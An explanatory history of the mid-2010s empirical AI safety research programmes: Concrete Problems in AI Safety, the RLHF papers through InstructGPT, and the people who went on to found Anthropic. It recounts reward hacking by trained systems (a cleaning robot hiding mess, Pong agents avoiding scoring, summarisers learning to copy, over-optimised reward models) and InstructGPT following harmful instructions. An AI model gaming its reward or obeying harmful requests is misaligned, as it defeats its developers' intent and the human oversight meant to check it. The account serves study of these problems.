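# The people and teams of the mid-2010s empirical AI safety agendas, and what became of them

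## What was the bet on studying present systems, and who made it?

AI safety is the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm that their builders did not intend. Much of it concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Researchers call the central technical problem alignment. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist then working on alignment at the AI laboratory OpenAI, described it to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours as making machines that are "trying to do the thing that we want them to do".

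Because no AGI existed in the mid-2010s, safety researchers could either work on the theory of ideal intelligent agents or experiment on the machine-learning systems of the day, programs that learn from examples or by trial and error, to look for small versions of failures that might matter later. Around 2016 a few people at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind chose the second approach, betting that lessons from systems that played Atari games and transcribed speech would still hold for systems nobody had designed yet. Their research programmes of roughly 2016 to 2019 make up the empirical safety agendas. Several of these people later founded the AI company Anthropic, ran safety teams at its competitors or started organisations that test AI models.

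### The field around 2015

AI safety was a very small field in 2015. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that year by the San Francisco grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists five organisations, three of them too new to have a budget figure. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford spent about $1 million a year, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took in $1,237,557 in 2014. Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that the subject got very little attention from dedicated researchers, and very little of that from people with substantial expertise in machine learning.

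MIRI's work relied on mathematics, formal logic and philosophy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes MIRI's main agenda as the mathematical foundations of AGI. Probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. One strand of MIRI's work concerned how to reason without that knowledge, such as how an agent should bet on the 50th digit of pi before calculating it. MIRI wanted to know how to design an agent that would reliably keep pursuing the goals its makers had given it, and that seemed to require a theory of how such an agent ought to reason. For lay readers, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates the problem with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron.

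In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, following a conference on the future of AI that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit, had held in Puerto Rico. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre on extinction risks that Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical work. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that in July FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. The winning projects included MIRI's work on superintelligent systems, a study of autonomous weapons and a study of AI's economic effects.

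Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that sum, and its staff described the opportunity as "early-stage field-building". They also noted that deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which was driving most of the progress in AI) was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects, and that some strong applicants from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were small for the effort.

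### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* filled the gap when it came out on 21 June 2016. In it, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five problems that they thought researchers could start experimenting on at once. The six authors, none of whom worked at DeepMind, were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Christiano of UC Berkeley.

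Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they traced to the way people specify and train machine-learning systems. Every such system has an objective function, a score that training pushes it to increase. For a speech recogniser the score might be the share of words it gets right, and for a Go program the share of games it wins. They sorted accidents by cause. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective and frequent checks, the system may do damage while it learns or when its surroundings change. They illustrated these problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

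Suppose a robot is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room. It may knock over a vase in its way, since its objective doesn't include vases. This is the problem of negative side effects. A designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising change in general, measured by the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state s_i and the starting state s_0. A robot with that penalty would resist all change, including changes made by people. Comparing the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had stood still works somewhat better, because this doesn't penalise changes the robot didn't cause. But standing still is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly goes limp while holding a heavy box isn't really being passive.

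Reward hacking exploits an easy solution to the objective that the designer overlooked. If a robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can switch off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque.

Scalable oversight is about guiding a system when asking people to judge its every decision would take too much of their time. The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones. It could always be right by asking everyone in the building about every object, but Amodei told Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for FLI, that nobody would sell a robot like that. He would not want one asking him questions every two minutes. The robot must therefore rely on occasional answers and easily available cues, and the danger is that the cues will sometimes mislead it.

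The remaining two problems concern learning. In safe exploration, a robot should try different ways of mopping without ever trying a wet mop on a power socket. Distributional shift occurs when people use a system in conditions that differ from those it was trained in, as when a robot that learned to clean offices goes to work on a factory floor. Some of the authors had seen this in speech recognisers they built, which did badly on noisy recordings but gave their transcriptions high confidence. The authors wanted a system in unfamiliar conditions to perform well often and to detect when it was performing badly. They suggested training a recogniser on a standard dataset and testing whether its confidence stayed accurate on accented and noisy speech.

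Few of these ideas were new. In Open Philanthropy's survey a year earlier, Amodei and Steinhardt, who were both advising the organisation, had already recommended work on learning values from people, calibrated confidence, making decisions easier to understand, and robustness to changes of context. They had also gone with Holden Karnofsky, later Open Philanthropy's executive director, to discuss strategy with MIRI in 2013, so they knew the older approach first-hand. The broom and the cleaning robot both go wrong by doing exactly what someone asked, but Amodei and colleagues differed from MIRI over method. They described MIRI's treatment of such issues as more philosophical and their own as the empirical study of practical problems in modern systems, and they thought talk of superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Amodei told Conn that he found the work of Nick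 Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writers on superintelligence, thought-provoking, but as a researcher he wanted for now to stay with the kinds of system that people were building.

### Would the lessons last?

Many people in machine learning thought the whole subject of AI safety was premature. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others took the danger seriously but thought that present systems would teach little about later ones. Karnofsky had once held a version of this view, which he described in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post of May 2016. He had believed that by the time AI transformed the world, its methods would be so different that present technical work was very unlikely to be relevant. He changed his mind because he now gave at least a 10% chance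 to such AI arriving within 20 years, which left less time for the methods to change, and because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that there were problems worth working on however long such AI took to arrive.

Christiano made the fuller case in November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that people might build with known machine-learning methods, without discovering anything new about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the work of aligning such an AGI.

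Christiano began by arguing that prosaic AGI had a more than 10% chance of being built, because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of thought. He thought people would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. That method works when the reward is easy to calculate, such as profit, but nobody knew how to use it to make a system carry out human wishes. He imagined an automated company trained to maximise profit, which might make better and cheaper widgets than its human competitors but might also manipulate governments. People could agree to deploy only weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain by it.

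Christiano thought the problem would become easier as AGI approached, but not by much. By definition, building a prosaic AGI would reveal no deep new fact about intelligence, so its builders could finish it and still not know how to align it. Researchers would work more efficiently, perhaps several times more, once they had the actual system to study. He also argued that there was a limit to how much more valuable earlier work would be if researchers knew the design in advance. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on some unknown detail of the design, and the most likely possibility has probability p. A researcher who assumes that possibility will be right with probability p, so knowing the detail in advance could multiply the value of the work by at most 1/p. If p is a quarter, the gain is at most fourfold. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times more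 if AGI came within 15 years than if it came later, and an early AGI was also the most likely to be prosaic.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety would need a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, given all the ways someone might solve it. He added that if aligning prosaic AGI was impossible, the world needed to know early, because avoiding catastrophe would then depend on agreements among developers.

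The division was less sharp than that exchange suggests, because MIRI had a machine-learning agenda of its own. Taylor (2016), who led it, listed eight research areas, many of which already interested the wider machine-learning community. But she and her colleagues required solutions to work on systems far more capable than any that existed. In the long run, a safeguard could not rely on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. A safeguard can easily succeed in a small experiment without meeting that requirement, because the system is too weak to find a way around it.

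Both positions survived into the era of large language models. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a later essay on the pessimistic side, argues that at least some parts of a design must rest on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. On the other side, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* predicts that future advances will resemble past ones, which would cause engineering problems but not make existing alignment techniques useless. The main disagreement is whether dangerous failures show up first in weaker systems, in a form that people can recognise and fix.

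Christiano's argument gives good reason to work on known methods, but it does not settle whether experiments on small systems predict what large ones will do. In 2016 he did not think the leading proposals were ready to test. He wrote that researchers would need some good ideas before they even knew which experiments to run. The teams that ran experiments anyway were also betting that the results would be informative.

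### The three groups in 2016 and 2017

Researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, led the work on *Concrete Problems*. By the end of August 2016, Amodei had moved to OpenAI. Olah was known for visualising neural networks and for explaining machine learning to a wide audience. His interest grew into interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally rather than how it behaves.

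OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and worked mostly on advancing the state of the art. Schulman was already there. Christiano, who finished his doctorate in 2017 according to Filan (2021), eventually ran its language model alignment team. In January 2017, in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, Amodei (2017) applied the list of five problems to OpenAI's new collection of training environments and presented examples of reward hacking, unsafe exploration and distributional shift. One slide was titled "Reward Hacking in the Wild".

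DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London, had already written a safety paper with the Future of Humanity Institute before *Concrete Problems* appeared. Jan Leike and Miljan Martic led the writing of DeepMind's own agenda in 2017. According to Everitt and colleagues, that agenda shared *Concrete Problems*' concern with side effects, gamed rewards, safe exploration and distributional shift. The DeepMind researchers also asked whether people can interrupt an agent safely and what happens when an agent can modify itself, which were closer to MIRI's interests. Leike had a theoretical background and had published on formal models of an ideal agent, once with Taylor of MIRI.

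None of the three groups yet worked mainly on language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, which also lets it write. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text. Any narrower training comes later.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more than any other technique to connect the 2016 agendas with these models. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind first tried it in 2017 on simpler systems. In RLHF, people repeatedly pick the better of two outputs. Researchers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, then train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Amodei had come close to describing a reward model in his interview with Conn, when he said a system that cannot ask about every action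 might need a proxy that is easier to consult and predicts whether a human is happy. He added that the system could do something unpredictable if the proxy went wrong.

As systems improved, the meaning of scalable oversight has broadened to cover methods for judging AI work that is too hard, long or costly for a person to check unaided. Christiano gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People could approve the design blindly, or refuse it and give up whatever such systems might achieve.

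### Recruitment as an aim

The people who launched the agendas said they wanted others to work on them too. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), the OpenAI announcement that accompanied the paper, Christiano and Greg Brockman noted that many machine-learning researchers doubted how much safety research anyone could do yet. They hoped the five problems would "inspire more people to work on AI safety research", at OpenAI or elsewhere.

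The month before, Karnofsky had written more bluntly that much of Open Philanthropy's near-term goal was to increase the number of people thinking about how to reduce the risks, particularly people with strong technical backgrounds. He thought this could be worth doing even if the research itself came to nothing. One category of planned grants, which he called "pipeline building", covered fellowships and similar programmes for people who would know both machine learning and the risks. He saw the technical problems partly as a way to draw people in, since it would be difficult to gather a community without concrete problems to work on. But he thought the plan would work best if the people he supported were doing good and plausibly useful research.

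He had some reason to think researchers would listen. His staff had asked 35 AI researchers to talk, seeking out sceptics in particular, and 25 had agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been hostile declined. Most of those who agreed had not thought much about the question. Christiano later told 80,000 Hours that, by his rough estimate, each big machine-learning conference now had a few papers aimed explicitly at getting AI to do what people want, up from one or none.

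The grants of 2016 and 2017 show that Open Philanthropy preferred OpenAI's approach to MIRI's. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research agenda and difficulty judging the technical quality of the work, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017). In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times as much, also over three years, and Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017).

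Open Philanthropy considered the money itself less important than being close to a leading AI laboratory that employed top talent and was explicitly working towards transformative AI. It thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted this description. Such a laboratory could make safety work respectable and offer careers to people who wanted to do it. The staff wrote that much of their other work on AI also put building a general field and culture ahead of any one line of research. They also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both at OpenAI by then, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

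The grant puzzled people at the time. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) and his readers discussed what the $30 million was really for. One suggestion was that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend that much on AI and no other organisation could absorb it. Hoffman replied that accepting this would mean rejecting the funder's own account, in which the partnership was the reason for the grant. It remains hard to establish what the partnership achieved. In a later forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter described Karnofsky as having made room for safety and governance concerns among OpenAI's leaders, but conceded that it is difficult to show what any one board member changed.

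Paying for safety through a laboratory that mostly did capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more able, involved a tension. Christiano was alert to it when he gave out money himself, and his undated call for proposals, *AI alignment topics*, asked for work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI carried no such restriction because it was for general support. Instead, the funder planned to assess after three years whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks.

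## How did OpenAI's early safety team come to work on language models?

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, with Amodei as his manager. Since 2015 he had been writing about what he considered the simplest plausible strategy for alignment, which was to have people judge an AI system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and train the system to take actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might act against people too quickly for anyone to correct it. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took little interest in what might go wrong afterwards.

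Christiano wanted to show that a system could learn from a practical number of judgements. By his own later account, he considered using synthetic feedback, with a program in place of the human judge, but Amodei convinced him that going straight to real people would be more compelling.

### Choosing between video clips

The project became a collaboration with DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them the task's real score. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind.

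Their version of RLHF worked as a loop:

1. The agent acts, at first randomly, and the software picks out pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or skips it if the clips are too hard to compare.
3. The reward model, a separate neural network, learns to give clips scores that match the choices people have made so far.
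4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to earn high scores from the reward model, and people compare clips of the new behaviour.

To fit the reward model, the researchers needed a rule that turns a pair of scores into a predicted choice. If clips A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

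Only the difference between the scores matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose clip A scores 1.5 and clip B scores 1.0. The difference is 0.5, and e^0.5 is about 1.65, so the odds are 1.65 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 62%. A difference of 2 would give 88%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. This is about 0.47 if the person picks A and 0.97 if they pick B, so picking B changes the network's scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

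On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, they beat the standard algorithm used for comparison, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car and the algorithm rarely passed one by chance. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no obvious scoring formula, using about 900 of their own comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

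The finished paper included synthetic feedback after all, as a comparison. On the robotics tasks, a human answer was usually 50 to 100 percent as useful as a synthetic one. Human feedback worked better than synthetic feedback on one task, where the researchers had asked people to favour a four-legged robot when it was standing upright.

After these results, cost was largely no longer an objection, at least for games. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run used about $25 of computing, while 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Reducing the number of comparisons further would no longer save much.

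They also found a failure that recurred in later projects. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless, repetitive rallies. Amodei and colleagues had described this kind of reward hacking a year earlier. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons during training, so that the reward model could learn from clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

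### A failed prototype and a larger team

Christiano wanted to try language next. He planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and, by the end of that year, a prototype of amplification, a scheme in which AI systems help people judge harder work. Both timelines turned out to be about 2.5 times too optimistic. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, later the lead author of OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-2, helped him build a prototype with an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The transformer, the design GPT-2 would use, was not yet available. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

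Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He too thought language was the most important domain for safety work, and by Christiano's account held that view more strongly. He planned to begin with RLHF and move on to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to train language models on human feedback. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

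The team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). Brown, Amodei and Christiano had worked on the 2017 experiments, and Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Radford and Irving were new to the series. The team argued that people express complicated values in language, and that debate and amplification would both require people and models to communicate. They also wrote that the work mattered for capabilities as well as safety.

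The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In two style tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a novel, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two tasks, it had to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters picked the best of four outputs at a time, which saved them from rereading the same passage.

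Language models brought a new difficulty. An agent learning Pong starts from nothing, but GPT-2 could already write, and training could ruin that ability. A model rewarded only for cheerfulness ended up producing strings such as "easily easily easily!". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's output, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that output, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. If training has made an output ten times more likely, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. The team used a β of 0.1 for news articles, so the penalty in that case would lower the score by about 0.23. The penalty also kept the model's output close to the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores were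 reliable.

The style tasks went well with only 5,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. They also preferred the happy continuations to those of a model trained against an automatic classifier of positive reviews 77% of the time, so the researchers had gained something by asking people instead of relying on a ready-made measure.

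### Raters who rewarded copying

The models trained to summarize mostly learned to copy. After 60,000 comparisons, raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. These figures made the researchers suspicious, and when they looked at the outputs, they found that the model copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% of the time for news. It chose what to copy with some skill, skipping greetings and other preamble, and the team called such models "smart copiers". But raters slightly preferred simply taking the first three sentences of the original, which needed no training.

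Copying did help keep the summaries accurate. In small samples that the authors checked themselves, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries made only claims that the original supported. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The team had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and raters could work quickly by looking for copied sentences. The reward model had learned the raters' choices quite well, whereas the one in Pong had misrepresented what people wanted, but the raters were not judging what the researchers intended.

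Much of the report is about why this was hard to notice. The team had hired its raters through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. When choosing the best of four outputs, two authors agreed about 60% of the time, and an author and a rater about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Some of these disagreements were legitimate, since one summary may be accurate and another more complete. In an earlier version, the team had asked for scores from 1 to 10, but these drifted as the raters got used to better outputs.

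The 2017 lesson about continual feedback held only in part. Collecting new comparisons during training seemed to help with summaries but made no difference to style. It also made the software much more complicated, because collecting data, fitting the reward model and training the language model all had to run together, and a bug in one stopped all three. The reward model might also learn from a careless rater's answers before anyone identified the rater. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect future comparisons in large batches.

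Their worst bug came from a code change that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the change also reversed the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, so the model kept writing fluently. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the reward reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the process, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can by pulling a cord.

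### Better raters, and a test to breaking point

Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team, which OpenAI called the Reflection team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), dealt only with summaries. Stiennon, Wu, Ziegler, Radford, Amodei and Christiano continued from the previous project, and Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss joined them. Irving had advised on earlier stages, and Beth Barnes helped to hire raters.

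The largest change was in how the team treated the raters. The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions. They then paid new raters to train, kept those who worked quickly enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, answered questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. Raters had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Guessing between the two summaries would give 50%.

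The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used models in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained using comparisons tended to write longer summaries, which raters liked, and length explained about a third of the advantage over imitation at the next size up, 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Although trained on Reddit posts, that model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained specifically on news.

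Stiennon and colleagues then deliberately pushed a reward model until it failed. They trained a series of language models against an earlier version of their reward model, each time further relaxing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The summaries got better for a while, then worse. With enough training, the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people tended to dislike. A reward model is therefore useful only up to a point, and because its scores keep rising after that point, the researchers needed people to check the outputs.

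They also tested what the reward model had learned by altering summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. However, it favored longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the better version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges chose it 76% of the time.

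The work took a lot of computation and human labour. The reinforcement-learning stage for the 6.7-billion-parameter model used about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one specialised processor running for 320 days, and the raters worked thousands of hours. But by then the team had a method it could repeat, and Christiano thought the result was close to ready for production.

### From summaries to customers' requests

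Some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's commercial models. Lowe eventually led this effort, which became a separate team. Others on the original team began work on tasks where people would need AI help to judge the answers. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, who had written a paper with him in 2017 while at DeepMind, took over the team.

Christiano has defended the decision to build RLHF as a necessary first step. More ambitious proposals such as debate use many of the same parts, and he thought few people would be persuaded to work on the speculative failures of a method nobody had built. He also valued the engineering practice, because he thought a safety community that avoided engineering, or any problem whose solution would make AI more useful, would struggle to put its ideas into effect later.

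*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the commercial version, InstructGPT. Lowe and Leike led the project, and Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano had all worked on the summaries. Only Christiano was an author of all four papers. John Schulman, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, had helped write *Concrete Problems* and was lead author of the paper on the reinforcement-learning algorithm that the team had used since 2019.

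InstructGPT had to handle almost anything a customer might type. The researchers took most of their prompts from people who were trying out earlier versions through OpenAI's website, and hired about 40 contractors to write answers and rank outputs. They first trained GPT-3 on example answers, many written by the contractors, to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model on 31,000 prompts to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drift as before.

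Ranking gave more data for each prompt a contractor read, since four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. But pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples instead of what they had in common. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this and took less computation. The researchers kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters, even for the largest language model, because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

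The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had a similar preference for InstructGPT.

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it could respond to a request by continuing it instead of fulfilling it. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When the researchers first gave GPT-3 a few examples of instructions being followed, the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won at equal size fell from 85% to 71%. The small model's victory over the large one is therefore better evidence of how well it follows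 instructions than of its knowledge or reasoning. The basic version of the training made the models worse at several standard tests of language ability, though Ouyang and colleagues mostly fixed this by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

The results on safety were more modest. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be toxic. It did no better on tests of social bias. During training, the researchers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, so the model usually followed instructions, even harmful ones.

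Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of contractors who mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and of the customers who supplied the prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer and listed several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this hedging by telling contractors to reward humility, and that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

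The final reinforcement-learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing a million billion calculations a second for a day). Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on this kind of alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. This made RLHF attractive and easy for a company to adopt, and it turned a safety technique into a way to improve a product.

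They presented the project as a test of alignment research on systems customers were using, which gave them evidence about what worked. They acknowledged that this approach did not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. The contractors could judge a frog story by reading it, so the experiments provide little evidence about work that raters cannot check.

Developers have since changed the training method. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several methods that do not necessarily need a separate reward model. One of them, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the language model directly on people's comparisons. Another needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output.

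When Ouyang and colleagues published their paper in March 2022, two of them had already left OpenAI. Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, which studied how to align future systems, and Amanda Askell was at Anthropic.

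## How did Anthropic come out of OpenAI's research and safety groups?

Anthropic, Askell's new employer, was then fourteen months old. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced in *Organizational update from OpenAI* that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. It credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction alongside Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. A handful of colleagues were leaving with him to start a project that they had told OpenAI would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". They founded Anthropic the following month.

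### Who left

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with US regulators on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The filing counts seven founders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and "five other co-founders". *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) names the five as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Only these seven belong to the company through which the founders vote, and they own almost equal numbers of shares.

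Counts of eight people usually add Benjamin Mann, an engineer who worked on GPT-3. Interviewers have introduced him as a co-founder. Counts of eleven include other OpenAI staff who moved to the new company around the same time. Mint reported in *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* that Amodei and "six others" left in December 2020. That is the right number of founders, but more people than that left OpenAI for the new company.

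The founders had done quite different jobs at OpenAI. The posts in the last column date from October and November 2026, except for McCandlish's.

| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Post at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Led safety research, then all research | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Managed research teams, then safety and policy | President and chair of the board |
| Tom Brown | Ran the engineering of GPT-3 | Chief compute officer |
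| Jack Clark | Policy director, formerly a journalist | Head of public benefit |
| Jared Kaplan | Research consultant on scaling, and a physics professor | Chief science officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Research on scaling | Chief architect (October 2025) |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability research | Leads interpretability research |

Dario Amodei, Brown and Olah had all written papers in the first empirical safety agendas. Kaplan and McCandlish came to AI from physics, and their best-known work at OpenAI was on predicting the performance of larger models. Five of the seven founders (all but Olah and Daniela Amodei) co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic therefore began with people who knew how to build a leading language model and people who worried about what one might do.

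Anthropic credits its founders Brown and Dario Amodei with devising the deep-learning version of RLHF, according to iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*, a Greek news report on the company's S-1. That is generous, since they shared the 2017 work with Christiano, its lead author, and with DeepMind.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020, with Brown and Dario Amodei among the authors. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. As long as a model had enough data and training, its loss fell along a smooth curve:

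L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is roughly the number of parameters in the model, and N_c is a constant. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a 16% reduction. Loss followed similar curves as data and computing increased. The equation doesn't predict which new abilities a lower loss will bring, but it gave the group reason to expect the next model to be better before they spent the money to train it.

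Some of Anthropic's founders had started scaling language models partly as safety work. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation the company recorded among its seven founders in 2024, Dario Amodei recalled that early language models were too weak for RLHF to accomplish much, so the people who wanted to try it also wanted larger models.

### Why they left

Dario Amodei has explained the departure in much the same way several times. In a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, he described a group inside OpenAI who believed, after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, that models would keep improving almost indefinitely with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give them good values. He said these people trusted one another and wanted to work together, so they left and started a company.

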